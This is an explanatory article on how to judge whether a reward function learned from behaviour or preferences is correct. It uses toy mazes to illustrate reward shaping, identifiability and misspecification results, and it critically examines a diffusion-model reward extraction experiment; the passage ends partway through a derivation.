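# How to tell whether a reward function learned from behaviour is correct

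## Learned rewards, and what it would mean for one to be correct

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, engineers usually write this rule by hand, with points for reaching a goal and deductions for a crash. Reward learning instead infers a reward function that fits evidence about what an agent is pursuing, or what people want from it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses that range from teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres to predicting taxi routes.

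Somebody then has to decide whether the learned reward is correct. This is hard partly because researchers use "correct" in at least five senses, and a reward can be correct in one sense but badly wrong in another.

### A maze with five squares

A small maze can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A robot begins on a start square, where it can wait or step forward to a junction. From the junction it can go left to a charging dock, ahead to a slow wall socket, or right, where it falls down a stairwell. Entering any of these three squares ends the run.

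The squares are the states, and the actions are waiting or moving in some direction. The dynamics determine which square each action leads to. A policy specifies which action the robot takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Later rewards are usually discounted, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1. States, actions, dynamics, discount and reward together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

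Suppose the robot's ground-truth reward, the one that drives its behaviour, is 10 for entering the dock, 5 for the socket, −10 for the stairwell and 0 for everything else, and that γ is 0.9. Going straight to the dock takes two steps and returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The socket returns 4.5, waiting forever returns 0, and the stairwell returns −9. The optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, is to go forward and then left. A policy's regret is how much lower its expected return is than the optimal policy's, under the ground-truth reward. A robot that always ends at the socket has a regret of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5.

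### Two ways of learning a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Say that someone has recorded twenty runs in which the robot goes forward and left every time. Many algorithms then follow a loop that Arora and Doshi set out. They guess a reward, find the best policy for it, compare that policy with the recordings, and adjust the guess, repeating until the policy and recordings are close. The main assumption is that the robot is good at earning reward. Some versions relax this assumption and allow mistakes, with those that lose a lot of reward being rarer than those that lose little.

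The other main source of evidence is comparisons between trajectories. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They modelled the probability that a person picks clip 1 as exp(total 1) / (exp(total 1) + exp(total 2)), where each total is the sum of the estimated reward over that clip. In the maze, without discounting, the run to the dock totals 10 and the run to the socket 5, so the predicted probability that a person chooses the dock is about 99.3%. Training adjusts the estimated reward until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. The method needs no demonstrations, so it works for behaviour that people can recognise but not perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

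A learned reward can remain useful after a change in the environment that makes a copy of the recorded behaviour useless. A copy of the twenty runs amounts to "forward, then left", which fails if the dock is closed, but a reward with a 5 on the socket still yields a sensible plan. Arora and Doshi give this as a main attraction of IRL, since even slight changes in the environment can make a policy unusable. Some users also want the reward for its own sake. Ng and Russell mention finding out which reward a natural system is optimising. These two kinds of user need different kinds of correctness, because a reward that makes a helicopter fly well would not tell a biologist which reward an animal is optimising.

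### Five meanings of "correct"

The table below compares the ground truth with three rewards that a learning method might produce for the maze. The names are labels used only here.

| Step | Ground truth | Shaped | Swapped | Action-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Forward to the junction | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, into the dock | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ahead, into the socket | 5 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
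| Right, into the stairwell | −10 | −20 | 5 | −20 |

The most literal test is whether the learned reward gives each step the same number as the ground truth. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a test. It plots learned against original rewards for each state-action pair, so a perfect reward would put every dot on the diagonal. The paper also checks whether the learned rewards induce the same preferences, which is necessary because a reward's numbers are a poor guide to what it encourages.

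The shaped reward shows why. It disagrees with the ground truth on four of the five steps and gives no reward for docking. Yet the run to the dock still returns 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9, the socket still returns 4.5, and the stairwell still returns −9. The change is an instance of potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ is 10 at the junction and 0 everywhere else, so the robot gains 9 on entering the junction and loses 10, discounted to 9, on leaving it. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that neither potential shaping nor multiplying the reward by a positive constant ever changes which policies are optimal.

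Two rewards can also be almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of multiplying the same reward by a tiny positive constant and by the negative of that constant. In the maze, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the dock differ by only 0.02, but a robot trained on the negative version heads for the stairs.

Most people who want a working robot would settle for a learned reward whose best policy in the robot's environment is also best under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) settled for roughly this in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but its policy performs close to the expert's when measured by that unknown reward.

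The swapped reward passes this test because it sends the robot to the dock, with zero regret. Nothing in the robot's behaviour would reveal that the reward has the socket and the stairwell the wrong way round. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses the same pattern to show how a check on behaviour produces false positives. In its example, a user ranks A above B above C, but the agent has learned A above C above B, so it goes to C once A is out of reach. If the dock in the maze is closed, the swapped reward sends the robot down the stairs for a true return of −9, when the socket would have given it 4.5. The reward's regret rises from 0 to 13.5.

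**The same ranking of all policies.** A stricter test compares every policy with every other, including poor ones and ones that choose at random. The swapped reward fails this test because it ranks "go to the stairwell" above "go to the socket". Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that training often fails to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order. If training never discovers the left turn, the robot will settle for the second-best policy, which under the swapped reward is going to the stairwell. Some ranking errors are also more serious than others. *FOUNDER*, a 2025 paper on agents that learn from task descriptions, argues that mistaking low-reward behaviour for high-reward behaviour does far more damage in training than overlooking some good behaviour.

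According to *STARC*, two rewards for a fixed maze rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by a combination of potential shaping, positive scaling, and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the action's average reward the same. It can also set the reward for impossible outcomes to any value.

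**The same optimal policy in changed environments.** That freedom causes problems when the maze changes. The action-bound reward ranks all policies in the original maze exactly as the ground truth does, because every return is 9 lower. But it attaches each number to an action, regardless of the square the action leads to. The number is how much the action loses compared with the best action available in the original maze. Suppose the two side corridors are crossed, so that left leads to the stairwell and right to the dock. Turning right is now optimal under the ground truth, but turning left is still optimal under the action-bound reward and has a regret of 18.

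Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple version of their method converges on a reward of this kind. They call a reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. One remedy they offer is to let the learned reward depend only on the state, which works if the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics meet a technical condition. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the learning data cannot distinguish rewards that differ by S′-redistribution, and the dynamics change in enough places, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. Their result relies on allowing rewards to depend on the state an action leads to.

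Potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the order of policies under any dynamics, but other changes to a reward can too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example. One reward function assigns 1 and 0.5 to two outcomes of a single action, another assigns 0.5 and 1, and both assign 0 to everything else. No shaping or scaling turns one into the other, but they order policies identically under any dynamics, since both reward taking that action as often as possible.

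**The same judgements as a person.** The last meaning replaces the ground truth with a person's judgements of behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of pairs of trajectories matches a person's. With no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a person ranks the four plain outcomes in the maze, from best to worst, as dock, socket, waiting, stairwell. The swapped reward has a perfect optimal policy, but it scores 0 because it agrees with this person on the three pairs that include the dock and disagrees on the other three.

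A reward that looks right on every plain route can still conflict with a person's judgement. A policy that turns left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time has an expected return of 5.4 under the ground truth, which is higher than the certain 4.5 of the socket, but an owner with one robot may well prefer the socket. Muslimani and colleagues give a similar example in which a car earns 10 for a safe drive and −50 for a crash, so driving with a 10% chance of crashing has a higher expected return than staying parked. Changing the stairwell from −10 to −100 would make the reward match the cautious owner's preference without changing the order of the four plain routes, so comparing only plain routes cannot distinguish the two values.

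The ground-truth and shaped rewards rank every policy in the maze alike, but they can still differ on short clips. *PAWS*, a 2026 method for learning from preferences, compares fixed-length segments because people judge long trajectories unreliably. If one clip shows the robot stepping forward and another shows it waiting, the ground truth gives both 0, while the shaped reward gives the step 9 and the wait 0. A person comparing the clips may agree with the shaped reward, since a step forward looks like progress.

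These five meanings therefore do not form a hierarchy in which each includes the ones below it. Which one matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. Google DeepMind (2021) made a related distinction for tasks in general, which a designer might define as a set of acceptable policies, an order over policies or an order over trajectories.

### What there is to check against

Even after settling what "correct" means, we need something to compare the learned reward with. This is easiest when the experimenter chose the true reward. Fu and colleagues trained an expert on a known reward, then gave the learning algorithm only the expert's demonstrations. With the true reward available, an experimenter can directly compare numerical values, rankings and regret. They can also build an oracle, a system used for comparison that has information the method under test lacks. Christiano and colleagues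 used a synthetic oracle that answered each comparison according to the real reward, and they separately trained agents on the real reward. But in such experiments, the agent being learned from usually behaves much as the learning method assumes. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely optimal, and rarely depart from optimal behaviour in the simple ways that standard models allow. Success in these experiments is therefore closer to a best case than to a prediction of how well the method will work with human demonstrations.

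In other cases, evaluators use a reference reward or a set of labels in place of the ground truth. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers could train a proxy reward on a large set of human data and use it to judge rewards learned from less data. People's rankings of trajectories can serve the same purpose. The comparison is only as good as the reference or labels used. If nobody labelled a run that ended in the stairwell, even high agreement with the labels doesn't test whether the learned reward for the stairwell is correct.

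Outside benchmarks, there is often nothing that can stand in for the correct reward. Christiano and colleagues say this is where their approach would be useful in practice. To evaluate it there, they stated a goal in ordinary language, asked a person how well the agent met it, and published videos. Arora and Doshi describe holding back some demonstrations and testing whether the learned policy matches them. Gleave and colleagues propose grouping rewards produced by different techniques or data sets, reasoning that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. That reasoning weakens if the techniques share an assumption about how the agent makes decisions, because they would then share the errors it causes.

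A wrong-reward baseline is possible even here. It repeats the same training run with a reward that is zero, constant, random or reversed. If a robot trained with a zero reward reaches the dock in half its runs, a learned reward that also gets it there half the time has made no measurable improvement.

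## Why behaviour does not settle which reward produced it

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because every policy then earns the same. An algorithm that looks only for a reward under which the recorded behaviour is optimal could therefore return zero everywhere. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin, but meeting that criterion is not evidence that the chosen reward produced the behaviour.

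### Why scaling and shaping leave no trace

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Potential shaping takes a little more work. Along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds this to the return:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. With finitely many states and γ below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Every trajectory from s₀ therefore loses exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. This is the core of the 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell.

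A delivery cart with three stops gives a numerical check. From A it can drive to B or C, from C only to B, and from B only to A. The discount factor is 0.5, and the potential is 2 at A, 0 at B and 20 at C.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 2 |
| A to C | 2 | 10 |
| B to A | 4 | 5 |
| C to B | 1 | −19 |

Under the original reward, the short loop through B earns 4 at every step, for a return of 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. One lap of the long loop through C is worth 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.5, and each lap counts for an eighth of the one before, so the return is 3.5 / 0.875 = 4. The shaped reward lowers both returns by 2, the potential at A, to 6 and 2. The cart therefore still takes the short loop, even though the shaped reward is five times as large for setting off towards C as for setting off towards B.

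### What each kind of data leaves open

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. Many IRL methods assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The value is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At the junction in the maze, a robot with β = 0.2 goes to the dock 72% of the time, the socket 27% and the stairwell 1%. Under the swapped reward, it would go to the socket 1% of the time and the stairwell 27%. Recordings of this robot could therefore show that the swapped reward is wrong, which no number of recordings of a perfect robot could do.

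Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined even when there is an unlimited amount of it.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
| Action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for unreachable steps |
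| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noise-free comparisons of fragments of any length | At least positive scaling and rewards for impossible steps, and more in some environments |

Noise helps in the last two rows because, in the standard model of comparisons, the error rate depends on how much the two clips differ in total reward. If a person prefers one clip to the other 73% of the time, the totals differ by 1, and 88% corresponds to a difference of 2. The choices of a person who never errs reveal only which total is higher. This advantage of noise disappears if people's errors follow some other pattern, and measuring these percentages requires showing the same pair many times.

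Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to find an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. Skalse and colleagues found that almost all the data sources they studied contain enough information to find such a policy. Noise-free comparisons are the exception, because a ranking alone does not determine how to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome.

### A second environment or a second discount factor

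Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Their agent earns the reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a known weight λ on the bonus. Suppose an observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly. The observer can then pick any number v(s) for each state and define

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state).

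The reward f produces exactly the observed policy. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 reward values to find, one for each state and action. Since the four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, the policy gives only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward.

The free numbers arise because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the later reward it leads to, and the agent's policy shows only the combined effect. An agent with the same reward weighs the two differently if its discount factor is different or its actions lead to different states. Cao and colleagues proved that the policies of two such agents determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the environments or discount factors differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized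 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. The data cannot identify the reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn it into the same shaped reward.

The cart fails this condition for any pair of discount factors. It has a choice only at A, so its four possible moves give four equations for six unknown potentials. Even when the condition holds, two nearly identical environments give nearly redundant equations, so small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

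If the form of the reward is restricted, behaviour in one environment can be enough to identify it. Cao and colleagues studied rewards that depend only on the state, and clarified the technical condition behind the remedy that Fu and colleagues proposed. Two states are linked if different actions from a single state can lead to them, or if a chain of such links connects them. When every action has only one possible outcome, the policy identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. A robot that must move one square at a time on a chessboard fails this condition, because it always alternates between black and white, so no black square is linked to a white one. Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from that of every white one leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged.

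### Reward or rationality

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the link between reward and policy a planner, which includes all of the agent's competence, bias and confusion. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

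If we don't know how well an agent plans, any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A robot that always drives to the dock may have a reward for reaching the dock and plan well, or a reward for reaching the stairwell and plan very badly. Watching it in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. A helper acting on the agent's behalf also risks high regret, because whatever policy it follows, its regret under some candidate reward is at least half the maximum possible.

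A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward, and they consider three absurd explanations:

- The agent has a reward of zero and a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy.
- The agent earns 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and greedily takes the highest immediate reward.
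- The agent loses 1 for whatever it does, and greedily takes the lowest immediate reward.

Applying the planner to the reward must produce the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three absurd explanations consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. A sensible explanation of a person has to contain much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what that person will pay for wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate.

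Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that sensible explanations are more complex with qualitative arguments, but it remains a conjecture. Another of their results holds without it. Reversing both the correct planner and the correct reward describes an agent that has the opposite goals and pursues them backwards. Its behaviour is identical, and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites, even if the correct explanation is as simple as any. The argument depends on the programming language, since a contrived one could give the correct answer the shortest code, but designing that language would require already knowing the answer.

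### Assuming, measuring or looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. An IRL method can build in such assumptions. The standard one is that the agent is roughly rational, which rules out the reversed explanation without testing it. That assumption is reasonable for an expert pilot, but less so for someone learning to fly.

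Researchers can also try to measure the planner by giving an agent tasks with known rewards. They can then learn a model of how it errs and use that model where the reward is unknown. They still have to assume that the agent plans the same way on both sets of tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another approach, which starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

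A third option is to use evidence other than behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. Either would explain her call. If Alice is a program, we could check her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and nobody has such names for the variables in a human brain.

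### When the model of the agent is wrong

Every IRL method assumes some planner, and the assumption is always partly false. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how wrong the assumption can be before the learned reward loses its guarantees. They consider a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward that, under the assumed planner, predicts the observed behaviour exactly. They ask whether that reward must have the same optimal policies as the true reward, or rank all policies in the same order.

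A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if that assumption is even slightly wrong. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality is safer, because it still finds the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. Suppose the maze robot goes to the dock 50% of the time, the stairwell 30% and the socket 20%. The learner correctly concludes that the dock is best, but it ranks the stairwell above the socket, as the swapped reward does. It is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if its sole mistake is the value of β. If habit takes the robot to the socket more often than to the dock, the learner gets even the optimal policy wrong.

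Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are worse, and Skalse and Abate found that nearly every behaviour model loses its guarantee under them. For example, suppose the cart's original reward is shaped for a discount of 0.5, using a potential of 1,000 at C and 0 elsewhere. Moving from A to C then gives a reward of 502, and moving from C to B gives −999. At a discount of 0.5, the short loop still returns 8 and the long loop 4, so a learner that assumes 0.5 cannot distinguish this reward from the original. The shaping terms cancel only at the discount they were built for, so at 0.49 the long loop returns about 15.2 and the short one about 7.8.

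A small mistake in the assumed discount or dynamics can cause a large error in the learned reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured this error with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores harmless differences such as shaping. They proved that no mistake in the discount or the dynamics is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one.

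These worst-case results show that a bad reward fits the data, but not that an algorithm will choose it. The cart's bad reward needs values of 502 and −999, and a method that favours small numbers would probably avoid it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may fail when the possible rewards are restricted. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount does not affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong discount does no harm. How much the problem matters for a given algorithm therefore has to be tested.

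### A deliberately wrong discount factor

One experiment seems to show the opposite. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that IRL often imitates an expert better when it assumes a lower discount factor than the expert's own. They ran two standard algorithms on four simulated grid-world tasks, the simplest of which was a 10 by 10 grid with four goals. The expert's discount factor was always 0.99. For each task they sampled ten environments, tried 20 lower discount factors and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The best discount factor was below 0.99 on all four tasks and with every amount of data they tested.

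Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A higher discount lets the learner choose from a larger class of policies, which makes it easier to fit the quirks of a small sample, while a lower one makes the learner short-sighted. They derived a bound on the lost return that adds the two effects, but it is very loose. At a discount of 0.9, the short-sightedness term alone allows a loss of 90 times the maximum reward, when no policy could lose more than 100 times that reward. The bound explains why an intermediate discount might perform best, but the evidence that one does comes from the experiments.

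The finding doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's results, because Xu and colleagues measured agreement with the expert's actions, not the accuracy of the reward. With plentiful data, one of their algorithms rarely disagreed with the expert even at very low discount factors, where it could match the expert's action in each state with hardly any planning. A reward that works this way is close to the second absurd explanation, in which the agent earns 1 for whatever it does. High agreement with the expert can therefore come from a reward that contains almost no information about goals.

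### What a test can confirm

A test can show only that a reward belongs to an equivalence class, which is a set of rewards that fit the test's evidence equally well, and this result depends on a stated model of how the agent behaves. Perfect runs to the dock fit every reward that makes the dock the best destination, including the swapped one. Recordings made with the dock closed would rule out the swapped reward if the robot still plans well when the dock is closed.

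A learned reward is incomplete without the behaviour model used to infer it, which includes the discount, the dynamics and the degree of rationality. Someone who infers a reward using a discount of 0.7 and then trains a robot on it using 0.99 is testing a different hypothesis from the one that fitted the data. Agreement with further behaviour cannot validate the model by itself, because a planner that minimises the negated reward would predict that behaviour equally well. Support for the model has to come from other sources, such as tasks with known rewards or the agent's code.

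## Recovering a known goal in navigation tasks

The simplest reward to build for a test with a known answer is one for reaching a particular location. An experimenter picks a goal in a maze, generates runs that head for it, and gives the runs to a reward-learning method without revealing the goal. The experimenter then checks whether the learned reward function is highest at the goal. Because the goal is a location on a map, nobody has to interpret the reward function.

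The experimenter also chose how the agent turns its goal into movement, usually with a competent planner, so success is weak evidence that the method works for agents that plan badly. Recovering the goal also tests only part of the reward function, because the goal is a single location and the function assigns a value to every location. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) ran this test 160 times in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*.

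### A reward from the difference between two models

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by removing noise. During training, its developers add varying amounts of random noise to real examples, and the network learns to remove it. To generate new data, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps. Some image generators work this way. In a maze task, each example is a trajectory, a long list of numbers for the agent's states and actions, and the model turns a random list into a plausible trajectory.

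At each step, the network's output amounts to a direction for changing every number in the noisy trajectory to make it look more like the training data. This direction, called the score, estimates the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of trajectories at that noise level.

Nuti and colleagues train two such models. The base model learns from runs between random points in the maze, and the expert model learns from runs that all head for one goal. Given the same noisy trajectory, both models push it towards a path that the maze allows, but only the expert consistently pushes it towards the goal. Subtracting the base score from the expert score leaves the pull of the goal. A separate network ρ, the reward, then learns to have that difference as its gradient. Its training minimises the average, over noisy trajectories x and noise levels t, of

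‖∇ρ(x, t) − (expert score(x, t) − base score(x, t))‖²

A corridor example illustrates the mechanism, using only the position where each run stops instead of its whole trajectory. Suppose the stopping positions are normally distributed, with centre 5 and standard deviation 5 for base runs, and centre 8 and standard deviation 1 for expert runs. The score of a normal distribution at position x is (centre − x) divided by the squared standard deviation, and the reward's slope is the expert's score minus the base's. At position 6 the scores are 2 and −0.04, so the reward rises with a slope of 2.04. At position 9 they are −1 and −0.16, so it falls with a slope of −0.84. The reward peaks at 8.125, where the slope is zero. This is slightly beyond the expert's centre because base runs become rarer in that direction.

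If both scores are exact, matching the gradients gives, for trajectories without noise,

ρ(x) = log p_expert(x) − log p_base(x) + constant

The extracted reward therefore measures how much more likely a trajectory is under the expert than under the base. The paper's background section writes this reward with the opposite sign. The extracted reward equals the expert's return, up to the constant, if the expert produces each trajectory with probability proportional to p_base × exp(return). This Boltzmann-style assumption about whole trajectories serves as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

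Real networks make errors, so the difference between two imperfect scores may not be the gradient of any function. Adding it up around a closed path could give a net gain, which is impossible for a gradient. Nuti and colleagues prove that a unique closest gradient still exists under a technical condition, and minimising the loss is a practical way to approach it. The procedure needs no simulator and avoids the repeated guessing and adjusting common in IRL.

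They call the result a relative reward, because it depends on the base model as well as the expert. For example, a base robot in the five-square maze might go to the dock, the socket and the stairwell a third of the time each, while an expert goes to them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The log ratios would then be 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20, which is a sensible ranking. If the base robot already behaved like the expert, all three would be zero. If the expert only went to the dock, there would be no data for ranking the socket against the stairwell.

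### Thirty-two goals in four mazes

Maze2D is a set of simulated mazes in which the agent steers a ball to a target by controlling its acceleration. Nuti and colleagues used four wall layouts, two simple and two more advanced. For each layout, they trained one base model on runs with random starts and goals, and eight expert models, each with its own fixed goal. They extracted a reward for each of the 32 experts and repeated this with five random seeds, using datasets of 10 million transitions.

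The reward network takes in short stretches of a run, 64 steps long in the open maze and 4 in the other three. The reward of a full 256-step run is the average over its stretches. To map the reward, the researchers computed it for many short stretches from the base data, then gave each grid cell the average over all the stretches that passed through it. They smoothed the map slightly to remove artefacts. A reward passed if the highest point on its map was within one grid cell of the true goal. They allowed this margin because the procedure that generated the runs treats the goal as a circle half a cell wide, although that circle extends only a quarter of a cell from its centre.

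The learned reward peaked at the goal in 125 of 160 cases (78.12% ± 6.40%). The rate was 78.75% in the simple mazes and 77.50% in the advanced ones. In a smaller experiment with 24 configurations and only 10,000 transitions, or tens of runs, the rate was 75.0%.

### What the 78% is worth

A method that picked cells at random would also succeed sometimes. Its success rate would depend on the number of open cells, so we have to assume something about the layouts to estimate it. If the simplest maze is an open room of three cells by five, an average of about six cells would count as correct, including the goal and its diagonal neighbours, and a random guess would succeed about 40% of the time. In a maze of narrow corridors with 50 open cells, perhaps four would count, so a random guess would succeed 8% of the time. If two of the mazes are like the room and two are like the corridors, the overall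 chance rate is 24%.

The method clearly beats that. But its nearly equal success rates in simple and advanced mazes would then reflect different levels of performance. If the method either finds the goal or guesses at random, a 78.75% success rate in the simple mazes, with a 40% chance rate, means that it finds the goal without guessing about 65% of the time. In the advanced mazes, 77.50% with an 8% chance rate means about 76%. The larger, advanced mazes would then provide the stronger evidence.

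The margin of ±6.40 points is probably too narrow. Nuti and colleagues computed it as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is 160, which treats every run as independent. But five runs share each goal, so a goal that is hard to find will tend to produce several failures. If the five seeds always agreed, there would be only 32 independent results, and the margin would be ±14.3 points, for a range of about 64% to 92%. The right margin is probably between the two. Even 64% is well above chance.

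The result with a thousandth of the data is less certain. The 75.0% success rate is 18 of 24 configurations, which gives a margin of ±17 points even if all 24 are independent. The result is consistent with no loss of accuracy from using less data, but also with a loss of 15 points.

Random guessing is a weak baseline. A stronger one would pick the cell where the most expert runs stop. Nearly all runs with a fixed goal should stop at that goal, so this guess would usually be right. It might well score above 78%, but the Maze2D results include no such baseline.

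The extracted reward is a log ratio, so it is also closer to a count of visits than it may seem. Suppose we applied the same formula to single cells. If every expert run visited the goal cell but only 4% of base runs did, the cell would score log 25, or 3.2. A corridor leading to it, used by half of the expert runs and a tenth of the base runs, would score 1.6. The peak is in the right place, but the planted goal gives the ball no reward for being in the corridor, which scores 1.6 only because expert runs use it more often than base runs do. A correct peak is therefore good evidence that the two diffusion models and the gradient matching worked, but much weaker evidence that the method found a reward rather than a record of where the expert goes. A task with no destination, such as running as fast as possible, is harder to solve by counting endpoints, and Nuti and colleagues also used extracted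 rewards to steer weak models of simulated walking robots.

### What a correct peak leaves open

If a learned reward peaks at the correct cell on a 20-cell map, the other 19 cells can still be ranked in any of about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders. The swapped reward, which confuses the socket with the stairwell, would pass a test that checks only the peak, because its peak is at the dock.

An agent may not go to the goal even if the learned reward is highest there. Suppose the map gives 1 per step at the goal, which is ten steps away, 0 in the cells in between, and, wrongly, 0.9 per step in the cell where the ball starts. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying put returns 9 and going to the goal returns about 3.5, so the best policy is to stay. Training a new agent on the learned reward would expose this error, and Nuti and colleagues did so as a further check.

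The test can also fail a good reward, such as the shaped one from the five-square maze, which peaks at the junction rather than the dock. Some of the 22% of failures could in principle be harmless, but we cannot tell which ones from the position of the peak.

Another check in the same experiment uses more of the reward function. For each expert, Nuti and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish equal numbers of base and expert trajectories using only the extracted reward. Its accuracy ranged from 65.33% to 97.26%, with a median of 84.49%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the log ratio of two probabilities is the best possible quantity for telling two sources apart, whether or not either source has a goal, so high accuracy confirms only that the network learned the ratio.

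Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the best achievable accuracy is unknown. Some base runs happen to head for the expert's goal. If a tenth of them look exactly like expert runs, no classifier can exceed 95%. The 65% accuracy in the worst case could come from a poor reward or from heavy overlap between the two sets of runs.

### Rewards from a single diffusion model

Later work dispenses with the base model. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, start from a diffusion model that generates actions for the current state. They assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, which picks action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s, a)/α)/Z(s). Here Q is the action's value, including a bonus for randomness, α is 1/β, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs gives

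log π(a|s) = Q(s, a)/α − log Z(s)

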